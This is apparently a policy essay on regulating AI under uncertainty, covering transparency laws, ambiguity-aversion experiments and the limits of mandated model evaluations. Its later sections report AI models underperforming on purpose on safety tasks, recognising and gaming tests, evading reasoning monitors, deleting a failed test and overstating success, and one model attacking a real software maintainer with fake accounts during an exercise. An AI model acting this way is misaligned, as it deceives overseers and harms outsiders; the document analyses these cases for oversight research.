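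| Accountability | Publish redacted documents and give authorities the full versions; let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors |
| Other duties | Label AI-generated content; protect whistleblowers; report serious incidents |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, the creation of a government institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts make the comparison. California has since adopted several of the goals, including incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

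Like Casper and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues want more transparency from developers, and they suggest that a registry of capable models might help. They differ mainly in wanting further research first, on which developers a law should cover and how much it should make them disclose. Casper and colleagues would pass the law now and use the resulting information to improve later ones.

### Whether these rules have known effects

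A register of AI models helps only if it leads to better decisions later, and nobody has measured how often that happens. In the example, a reporting rule that revealed U's exact success rate would be worth up to 5.6 units. If there is a 30% chance that the reports are informative and that the government acts on them, that value falls to 1.7 units. The rule's value therefore depends on another unknown number, the chance that it leads to a better choice.

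This second number is easier to learn about, which is the best argument for starting with such rules. Within a year or two, without waiting for a catastrophe, a regulator can see whether developers filed their reports, whether outside testers reached the same conclusions, and whether anyone changed a decision as a result. Incident reports can also alert regulators to harms that nobody foresaw, which Howell thinks no preventive rule can address.

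Casper and colleagues, however, are too quick to treat the downside as negligible. They compare the burden of unnecessary paperwork with the whole range of large-scale dangers from AI, but they should compare it only with the part of those dangers that the paperwork would remove. Some of the goals also require more than paperwork. Outside assessments need qualified assessors with access to the model, and labelling requires changes to the product.

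They also argue that the burden would be light because leading developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments. But if a law requires only what companies would have done anyway, it achieves little as well as adding little burden. It would help only by binding developers who had made no promise and preventing the others from abandoning theirs under commercial pressure.

Reporting duties may also change what companies choose to find out. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because opponents can use the documents in court. A duty to keep records counteracts this, but a company that must report every danger it discovers has a reason not to look hard. Letting courts compare developers' documents is partly meant to solve this problem, because a company that recorded much less than its competitors would look careless. It is unknown whether judges could make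 such comparisons well.

Some critics fear that reporting requirements would lead to tougher restrictions. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but only if the reported information persuaded legislators that restrictions were necessary. Anyone who wants policy to follow evidence should find it hard to object to restrictions adopted for that reason.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues present this dispute as a dilemma. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Developers faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when tests could not rule out that some new models would help novices make biological weapons. Several companies released the models with extra safeguards, without waiting for proof of harm. This was easier than passing a law, because a company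 can remove a safeguard as soon as better evidence shows it is unnecessary.

The evidence behind their assessment ends in December 2025, and the faster progress that METR has since estimated at Anthropic makes both mistakes more likely. Studies of today's models and rules designed for those models both go out of date sooner, so faster progress shortens how long a government can reasonably wait but is not in itself a reason to regulate early. Governments have more reason to prefer rules that officials can revise quickly and studies that produce results within months.

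Anthropic's redactions in METR's report also support the argument about selective disclosure, because legislators who waited for evidence would not have seen the redacted material. A law giving a public body access to that material could have helped legislators judge how fast AI was advancing, but they would still have needed separate evidence on whether any proposed safety rule worked.

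## Is it a mistake to prefer a policy with a known success rate?

A government that can no longer wait for evidence has to fund either Policy K or Policy U. Many people would choose K because its success rate is known, even though that rate is 40% and the midpoint of U's range is 50%. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether this preference for known probabilities, called ambiguity aversion, is a mistake.

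### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg described the preference for known odds in 1961 with two thought experiments. In one, you bet on red or black, choose one of two urns, and win a prize if a ball drawn from it is your colour. The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Most people choose the first urn, whichever colour they bet on.

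No set of probabilities fits this choice. If you would rather bet on red from the known urn, you must think the chance of red from the unknown urn is below 50%. If you would also rather bet on black from the known urn, you must think the same about black, but the two chances can't both be below 50% because they have to add up to 100%.

The other experiment uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions.

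| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |

People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which makes sense only if they think red is more likely. They also tend to prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Since yellow wins in both of these bets, this makes sense only if they think blue is more likely than red. Together, the two preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

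With two urns, choosing the known one doesn't lower your average winnings if you have no reason to expect one colour more than the other. But choosing K over U gives up 10 units on average if every rate in U's range is equally likely. So to judge whether ambiguity aversion could lead an official to fund K, we need to know how strong it is as well as how common.

### Negotiators, actuaries and students

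In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested 80 participants from 49 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Each compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with three other urns. A correct guess could win €50, though only about one participant in 50 played for real money.

| The other urn | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the other urn |
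|---|---|---|---|
| 100 balls in unknown proportions | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| All red according to one expert, all black according to another | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| All red or all black, depending on a coin toss | 30% | 51% | 19% |

The urn with two experts most resembles a disputed AI rule. The instructions described both experts as experienced, with excellent track records, but about half the participants preferred known odds to a bet whose odds the experts disagreed about.

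The coin-toss urn offers exactly even odds, so it tests whether people can work out a simple two-step gamble. Of the 46 participants who preferred the known urn to the unknown one, 22 were indifferent between the known urn and the coin toss. Poor arithmetic does not explain why those 22 avoided the unknown urn, and Berger and Bosetti conclude that many policymakers dislike unknown probabilities themselves.

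But only 43 of the 80 people counted as "policymakers" were negotiators. The rest included campaigners, academics and people from business. The negotiators were also worse at the arithmetic. Only 15 of them treated the coin toss as equal to the known urn, compared with 26 of the 37 others, so confusion could account for more of the aversion among negotiators, who have the most influence.

Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, compared 84 actuaries, who price risk for a living, with 125 university students. They asked each person how much guaranteed money they would accept instead of a bet on the colour of a card. On average, both groups valued a bet on a deck of unknown composition about 19% less than a bet on a deck that was half red and half black. When the odds were known but took two steps to work out, students valued the bet about 14% less, and actuaries only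 about 2% less. Expertise seems to protect people from mistakes in working out the odds, but not from ambiguity aversion.

A 19% discount would reduce U's average of 50 units to 40.5, almost the same as K's 40. The comparison is rough because a bet on cards is very different from a public policy, but it suggests that an ordinary degree of ambiguity aversion could cancel nearly all of U's advantage.

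### Experiments in which the aversion looks like an error

Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, offered 708 Americans a bet whose chance of winning was unknown but never below 50%. A player draws a ball from an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions, puts it back and draws again, winning $3 if the colours match. The chance of a match is 50% if half the balls are red, and higher for any other mixture. If a third are red, for example, it is (1/3)² + (2/3)², or 5/9. Even so, 54.9% of the participants valued a bet with a known 50% chance more highly. On average, participants would pay about 17% more for the bet with the known chance.

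The equivalent in policy would be to choose K even if U were certain to work at least 40% of the time. That is clearly a mistake if people understand the options. Participants seemed to understand that uneven urns were better, because they valued the bet about twice as highly when at least 95 of the 100 balls were red as when between 40 and 60 were. But Jabarian and Lazarus could not rule out that people thought the two draws came from separately filled urns. If so, the unknown odds could have hurt them, and their caution would be less obviously wrong.

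Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, found much less aversion. They used decks with a known share of red cards and unknown shares of black and white, and varied the share of red until each person was equally willing to bet on red or black. Someone who thinks black and white equally likely should reach that point when a third of the cards are red. An ambiguity-averse person would still choose red when it was somewhat rarer. Treating black and white as equally likely predicted people's choices better than maximin or the Hurwicz rule did, and ambiguity aversion had only a minor effect. In a model that fitted two of the three versions of the experiment, people departed from their usual preferences in the cautious direction 20% of the time and in the other direction 10% of the time.

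Binmore and colleagues took care to prevent suspicion, which may explain part of the difference. They counted out a practice deck in front of the participants and shuffled it in a machine. They also cite a study that found more aversion after its researcher mentioned the possibility of deceit. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, think suspicion is the main explanation. In their view, people learn to avoid unknown odds because an opponent can often manipulate them in ordinary life, and they keep the habit in a laboratory even though nobody there can manipulate the odds.

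### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that ambiguity aversion leads to choices that people would find embarrassing if someone explained them. In their example, which uses the urn of 90 balls, yellow wins and you may choose red or blue as a second winning colour. A cautious person chooses blue, because "blue or yellow" has a guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning.

Suppose someone offers to tell you whether the ball is yellow before you choose. If it is not, the chance of blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red anywhere from 1/3 to 1. You would then choose red, out of the same caution as before. So if you accept the information, you will win on red or yellow, which is the bet you rejected. If you foresee this, you will refuse to be told, although the information is free and true.

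You could avoid the problem by sticking to blue whatever you learn, but then money you have already spent can affect your choice. Suppose the prize is $10 and yellow wins only if you pay a fee in advance. A cautious person pays a $3 fee and plans to bet on blue, but refuses to pay a $4 fee and bets on red. Once they learn that the ball is not yellow, the fee makes no difference to what either colour would win, but it still determines which colour they choose. Sticking to a plan may not remove the dislike of information either. Li (2015) proved that people who stick to their plans are averse to partial information exactly when their preferences have a certain property closely related to ambiguity aversion.

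Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that refusing free information reflects trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. One could compare this refusal to a smoker throwing away cigarettes to avoid temptation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject such comparisons because people can change how they think about odds, but a smoker cannot reason away a craving.

The objection would be serious for an official who turned down the results of a safety test, but it does not apply to every cautious choice. For example, an official who follows maximin should welcome a free study that reveals U's exact success rate, because K would still be available. The difficulty arises when partial information removes a guarantee, as it does with "blue or yellow".

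### Admitting that the evidence is thin

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) defend people who refuse to assign a probability. They argue that rational beliefs must be supported as well as consistent. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but the belief is still irrational.

Gilboa and colleagues imagine a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard programme for newborn babies. The vaccine would prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows how many. Some babies will die whatever the official decides, and their parents may sue. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to choose a probability arbitrarily and act on it. The official could instead follow a default, such as common medical practice, or plan for the worst case. They concede that neither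 approach is perfectly rational, and suggest that some decisions have no perfectly rational option.

They also find the sure-thing principle less convincing for two urns than for one. A critic has to imagine drawing from both urns to show that people's choices between them break the principle, although only one draw happens. With a single urn, everyone can see afterwards whether the ball was yellow. Choosing a policy is more like choosing between two urns, because a government that funds K will never learn what U would have done in the same circumstances.

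This is a good defence of an official who declines to name a probability for U, but it does not show that K is better. Not knowing U's rate is no evidence that the rate is low. A default could also favour U, if most similar countries had already adopted it. Minimax regret doesn't require a probability for U either, and it selects U. Anyone who funds K therefore needs a reason beyond U's unknown rate.

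### How the preference can distort a budget

A policy's success rate is easier to measure when the harm it targets is common, so a government that funds only policies with measured success rates will tend to neglect rare harms. Suppose policy K prevents 40% of losses from AI-assisted fraud, while policy U prevents between 10% and 90% of losses from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. If the expected losses from the attacks are more than four times those from fraud, U prevents more harm even at its lowest rate, but an official who compared only the quality of the evidence would choose K.

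The preference can also perpetuate itself, because a new measure cannot build up a record until someone funds it. Suppose K's success rate is 52%, slightly above U's average of 50%, and a government chooses between them every year for 100 towns. If it always funds K, it saves 52 towns a year on average. If it tries U for one year and learns its rate, it saves 2 fewer towns that year on average. In every later year, it can fund whichever policy is better. There is a 47.5% chance that U's rate is above 52%, and the average rate in those cases is 71%, so the government can expect to save

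0.525 × 52 + 0.475 × 71 ≈ 61 towns a year.

The trial loses 2 towns once and gains about 9 in each later year. When a government can learn from its choices, an unknown success rate can be a reason to try a policy. This argument is much weaker for measures against rare catastrophes, because a year of using such a measure may reveal almost nothing about whether it works.

### When a known rate deserves extra weight

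A known rate makes it easier to hold officials to account. The health official could defend a measured vaccine to bereaved parents and in court by showing its figures. The public can also detect poor work more easily. If K normally saves 40 towns in 100 and this year saves 20, something has probably gone wrong, whereas almost any result would fit U's range. But officials may also favour K because its failures are easier to excuse. If they reject a better policy for that reason, nobody will complain, because the people it would have saved can't be identified.

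Known rates are also valuable when one mistake could affect everything, as in the earlier example of a country that could not shelter the people of 90 ruined towns. That danger comes from relying on the same unknown policy everywhere. Suppose the government tried 100 unrelated measures, one in each town, each with U's range of possible rates. The good and bad measures would largely cancel out, and about 50 towns would survive, give or take 5. K, if it works independently in each town, would save about 40, with the same margin. The government would therefore save more towns with the unknown measures and be about as sure of the result. AI safeguards may be too similar for this to work. If they all rely on models refusing harmful requests, one new jailbreaking technique could defeat all of them.

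Caution also makes sense when an opponent can influence the odds, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that ambiguity aversion is rational in that case. Attackers will look for the circumstances in which U fails, and a company selling an untested safeguard may already know that it works badly. Officials can allow for this by lowering their estimate of U's success rate, without treating unknown odds as bad in themselves. They should also lower their estimate for K if attackers have had time to adapt since researchers measured its rate.

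None of these reasons applies to a single choice between two measures that differ only in how well officials know their rates. If the best estimate for U is 50%, a measure with a known 40% success rate protects people less.

### From urns to policies

Experiments with urns are weak evidence of how officials choose policies. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that there is little evidence that bets on urns predict decisions in other settings, although some studies support a link. Their participants bet for their own gain, while a minister spends public money, takes advice and has to persuade colleagues.

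The results also depend on the kind of bet. Most of these experiments used odds near 50%. Aydogan and colleagues note that people often prefer unknown odds when winning is unlikely, so officials might favour an untested measure over one with a known success rate of 2%. Binmore and colleagues cite studies in which most people preferred unknown odds when betting on losses instead of gains. An official could see the same safety policy as saving 40 towns or as losing 60. Aversion to unknown odds also tends to be stronger when people see the known and unknown options side by side, as they would in a briefing that compared K with U.

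Even if we could reliably measure officials' ambiguity aversion, we could not predict from it whether they would support a particular AI rule. Berger and Bosetti cite climate models in which ambiguity aversion justifies larger cuts in emissions, because the unknown probabilities concern how severe the damage will be. With AI, the effect of the rule may be as uncertain as the danger. An official who dislikes unknown probabilities could support a rule because nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, or oppose it because nobody can say how well it would work.

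## How much can be known about the effects of mandated evaluations

Mandated evaluation is a legal requirement that an AI model be tested for dangerous abilities or behaviour by its developer, an outside body or the state. Nobody has measured how much harm such a requirement prevents, so it resembles Policy U more than Policy K. Even so, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, about three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced models, and nearly 30 countries have backed a call for independent evaluations.

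### Who has to test what

The European Union has gone furthest in mandating evaluations. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, partly by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

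California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but largely lets them decide how to test their models. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors (CIO Dive). Neither law requires developers to commission tests. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that officials have until May 2027 to publish criteria for the verification bodies, and until December 2027 to complete the main work on the register.

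Newsom also asked a group of four experts whether the law should go further. The options included placing auditors inside AI companies, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. In November the group recommended compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). From 7 December, California's legislators can introduce bills to require such testing.

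Federal AI testing in the United States is voluntary. By May 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had testing agreements with five developers (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). In June, an executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Congress is considering bills that would write testing into federal law but has not passed any.

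### From a test to a harm averted

For an evaluation to prevent harm, the test has to detect the danger, someone has to act on the result, and the action has to avert the harm. If we know how often each step succeeds once the previous one has, we can multiply the three rates to find how often all three succeed. The ranges below are illustrative.

| Step | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
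| The test detects the danger | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Someone acts on the result | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The action averts the harm | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.77 |

An official should not use the midpoint of the final range as a best guess. The midpoint is 40%, the same as Policy K's success rate, but if every rate within each step's range is equally likely and the steps are independent, the average success rate is 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.725, or 24%. The average is lower than the midpoint because a high overall rate requires high rates at all three steps. The steps may not be independent, however, because a blatant danger is both easier to detect and harder to ignore. That dependence would raise the average.

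Better evidence about the second step would help most, because its range is proportionally the widest. If officials knew that someone acts on 55% of worrying results, the overall range would narrow to 8–47%.

The chain gives the effect of testing, which is larger than the effect of a law that requires testing, because leading developers already evaluate their models. A policy's success rate is the share of harms it prevents out of those that would occur without it. Suppose voluntary tests would avert 30 of every 100 harms and a legal duty would raise this to 40. The law then prevents 10 of the 70 harms that would otherwise occur, a success rate of 14%. A law can also have effects outside the chain. Developers may train a model more carefully if they expect an outside test, or a pass may give false reassurance.

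### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 opportunities to do something dangerous and it never does. If the model's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time.

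An upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate may not be reassuring, because a model that handles ten million tasks a day could stay just under it and still fail almost 30,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers could reach 1,000 runs by repeating 25 scenarios 40 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, they have effectively sampled only 25 situations, and the bound is nearer 3/25, or 12%.

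Most importantly, the trials have to resemble actual use, since the bound applies only to the mix of situations that the testers sampled. Tests on randomly chosen ordinary requests show little about what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker searches for the rare request that works.

A clean result is also weak evidence of safety if the test often misses dangerous abilities. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 1.1%. If it catches only 30%, the chance falls only to 7.2%. A positive result would prove the danger in both cases, so even the weaker test can be worth running, provided nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

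### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Testers may miss an ability because they write poor instructions, allow too few attempts or give the model the wrong tools. Researchers call the work of drawing out an ability "elicitation". In its tests for biological danger, Anthropic had teams of specialists attempt difficult research projects with its model Mythos 5.2, and no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had serious technical problems, which Anthropic thought might come from its software rather than the model. The blogger thezvi quotes both findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The result is only a lower bound on the model's ability, because a group with better software might have scored higher.

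A model can also perform below its ability. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* calls this "sandbagging" when the model does it to appear less dangerous. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI found similar behavior in its model GPT-6 Astra. Researchers gave the model matched coding tasks and described some as safety research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on those tasks and about 16% on the others. An evaluator who saw only the safety research results would have underestimated the model's performance by more than a third.

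OpenAI's Marcus Williams wrote that there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and suggested that the model might regard such tasks as suspect but be reluctant to refuse them openly. Either way, the score is misleading for a regulator, and the usual checks did not help. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitoring software did not flag misconduct.

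### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes it much harder to argue that tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises the main points. More powerful models are better at spotting inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain response. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next.

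AI models can quickly become able to recognise safety tests. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising that they were being evaluated to doing so nearly as often as American models. A regulator who spent a year approving a standard test could find that most new models recognised it.

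Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators who could examine the model's internal workings connected signs that it took its situation for a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

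If test awareness only hid failures, testers could correct for it by discarding the runs in which the model recognised the test. With 43% awareness, 1,000 clean runs would count as 570, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 0.5%. With 90% awareness, only 100 runs would count and the bound would be 3%. Even this could be too optimistic, because models may be most likely to recognise the scenarios that offer the strongest incentive to misbehave, leaving mostly mild ones.

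But awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in a safety test and in similar situations in real programming work. The test checked whether a model would respect a warning it came across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real cases.

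The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect the warning, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test concerned "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, it succeeded only 23% of the time. The right response to such an attack is to ignore the planted text. When Hsu and Arnesen changed the instructions to tell a model that it was in an evaluation, there was no significant effect, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

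Another experiment found the opposite bias. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In one test environment, the model took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

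Together, these results show errors in both directions, and the size of the errors depends on the model and on what it infers the test is about, so regulators have no standard correction. A consistent bias would be easier to handle. If models always behaved better in tests, for example, officials could add a safety margin.

Counting how often models mention being tested does not show how often they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have been less likely to mention the ones it recognised.

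### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 a model's confusion between a test and reality put outsiders at risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), was a failed attack in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it.

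Mythos 5 had described its targets as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much the attack depended on that belief. They replayed the run in a sealed simulation and edited the model's notes to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

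How a law defines an evaluation can affect whether the evaluation detects a danger. A test made up of questions would have found that Mythos 5 understood the limits, and only a test of what it did over a long task revealed the danger. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations that they identified as harmful when asked directly.

Newer models did better, but Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack, possibly in part because it more often reasoned that someone might be evaluating it. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, since models sometimes write this when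 their surroundings are real.

### A rate known in tests and unknown in use

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes results from its own tests of leading models. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats by exploiting a loophole instead of doing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

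These figures are precise, but they describe what models do when testers give them a chance to cheat. To estimate how often a model cheats in ordinary work, we also need to know how often ordinary work offers such a chance. The table shows the expected number of cheats in 10,000 tasks under two assumptions about how often it does, if the models behave in use as they did in the test.

| | One task in 10 has a loophole | One task in 1,000 has a loophole |
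|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 628 | 6.3 |

According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks such chances come up many times a day, and so wants developers to aim for a rate very close to zero. That target is reasonable, but it does not supply the missing number.

A buyer choosing between the two models might not need that number, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats almost 80 times as often under either assumption. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference. Smaller gaps are less reliable. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, but in peralice's unfinished benchmark Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%.

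Evaluation awareness casts doubt on the best scores in particular, because the model at the top of Gray Swan's list may be the most honest one, the one that most often recognises a test, or both. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, in which the company reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading software that monitors its written reasoning.

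Researchers can sometimes study real use directly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. Severe cases of agents evading monitoring occurred in about 2% of them, as did severe cases of agents overstating their success. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. These rates do not depend on a guess about how often agents encounter situations that lead them to misbehave. But they come too late to inform a decision about whether to release a model, and they cover only the sessions Zhang could obtain.

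Developers have far more data from user conversations than outside evaluators do, but usually cannot share it because of user privacy. OpenAI acknowledged in a post that the most informative evidence about frontier models is often available only to the companies that built them. It has begun using recent conversations to simulate how a new model would behave after release. This makes tests more realistic, though a model can still recognise the simulation if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

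### Whether anyone acts on the result

Developers do sometimes act on evidence of danger. Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Test results also led the companies that Bengio and colleagues describe to add safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. When tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse.

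Developers may release a model despite a worrying test result. The same two OpenAI models reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, and OpenAI released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. It also released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the increase in evaluation awareness and the evasion of monitoring. These could have been good decisions, but an official who had assumed that a "Critical" rating would prevent release would have overestimated the test's effect.

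It can also be unclear which result would have led to action. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model did not cross its next threshold for biological danger. thezvi agreed but complained that the company had not made clear how much higher the number would have to be to cross it.

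Governments have a shorter record. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models, and it lifted the controls by the end of the month. A government can evidently cut off access to a model quickly, but officials cited national security concerns rather than a failed evaluation. Hatheway noted that the federal review discussed in May would not necessarily have let anyone block a release. A rule that requires testing does not oblige anyone to act on the results unless it also makes release depend on approval.

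We can't calculate from these cases how often companies act on worrying evaluation results. We only hear about a case when the company announced its response or published a result that outsiders thought deserved one, and nobody counts the worrying results that companies kept to themselves. Unlike the detection rate, this rate would be fairly easy to measure if a law required developers to report every result above a set level and explain what they did about it.

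A test before public release may also come too late, because companies use new models internally first. In a post on long-running models, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model after several incidents. The California experts' proposal to test at every stage of development would address this.

### Whether acting averts the harm

The same post contains some of the most direct evidence on the third step. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and found that when it improved the model's results on them, the model also behaved more safely in real use. Few studies have linked test scores to behaviour outside the test. However, this is one developer's account of its own model, and safer behaviour is not the same as a measured reduction in harm.

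When a developer responds by withholding a model, the benefit depends on which other models attackers can use. Suppose attackers could have used the withheld model for two years, but a competitor releases an equally capable one after six months. Withholding the model then prevents about a quarter of the attacks, or more if software companies use the six months to repair the flaws it can find. Without such repairs, the third step would succeed less often than the lowest rate in the table, 50%.

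A similar limit applies when a test leads one developer to strengthen its model's defences, because this does not protect people who use a weaker model. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, attackers who had 15 attempts compromised the most resistant model 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time.

### Evaluators paid by the companies they test

Outside evaluators usually work under contract to the developer whose model they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful so that companies will let them back in. A METR staff member told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR receives computing credits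 from developers, as Hatheway notes, and also relies on them for access to models before release. Changing who pays evaluators would therefore remove only part of the pressure.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares letting AI companies choose their evaluators to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. Shopping around could greatly reduce the chance that the public learns of a danger. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 70% chance of finding a particular danger. If a company hires three evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report, the public learns of the danger only if all three find it, and the chance of that is 0.7³, or 34%. If the company has to publish all three reports, only one evaluator needs to find it, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.3³, or 97%.

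The second figure assumes that the evaluators make unrelated mistakes. If all three run similar tests and the model recognises them, the extra reports add little. Still, the comparison supports giving several groups the same access as developers' own safety staff, which more than 200 researchers and evaluators requested in a letter they signed in September 2026. The signatories also asked for evaluators to have full control over what they publish.

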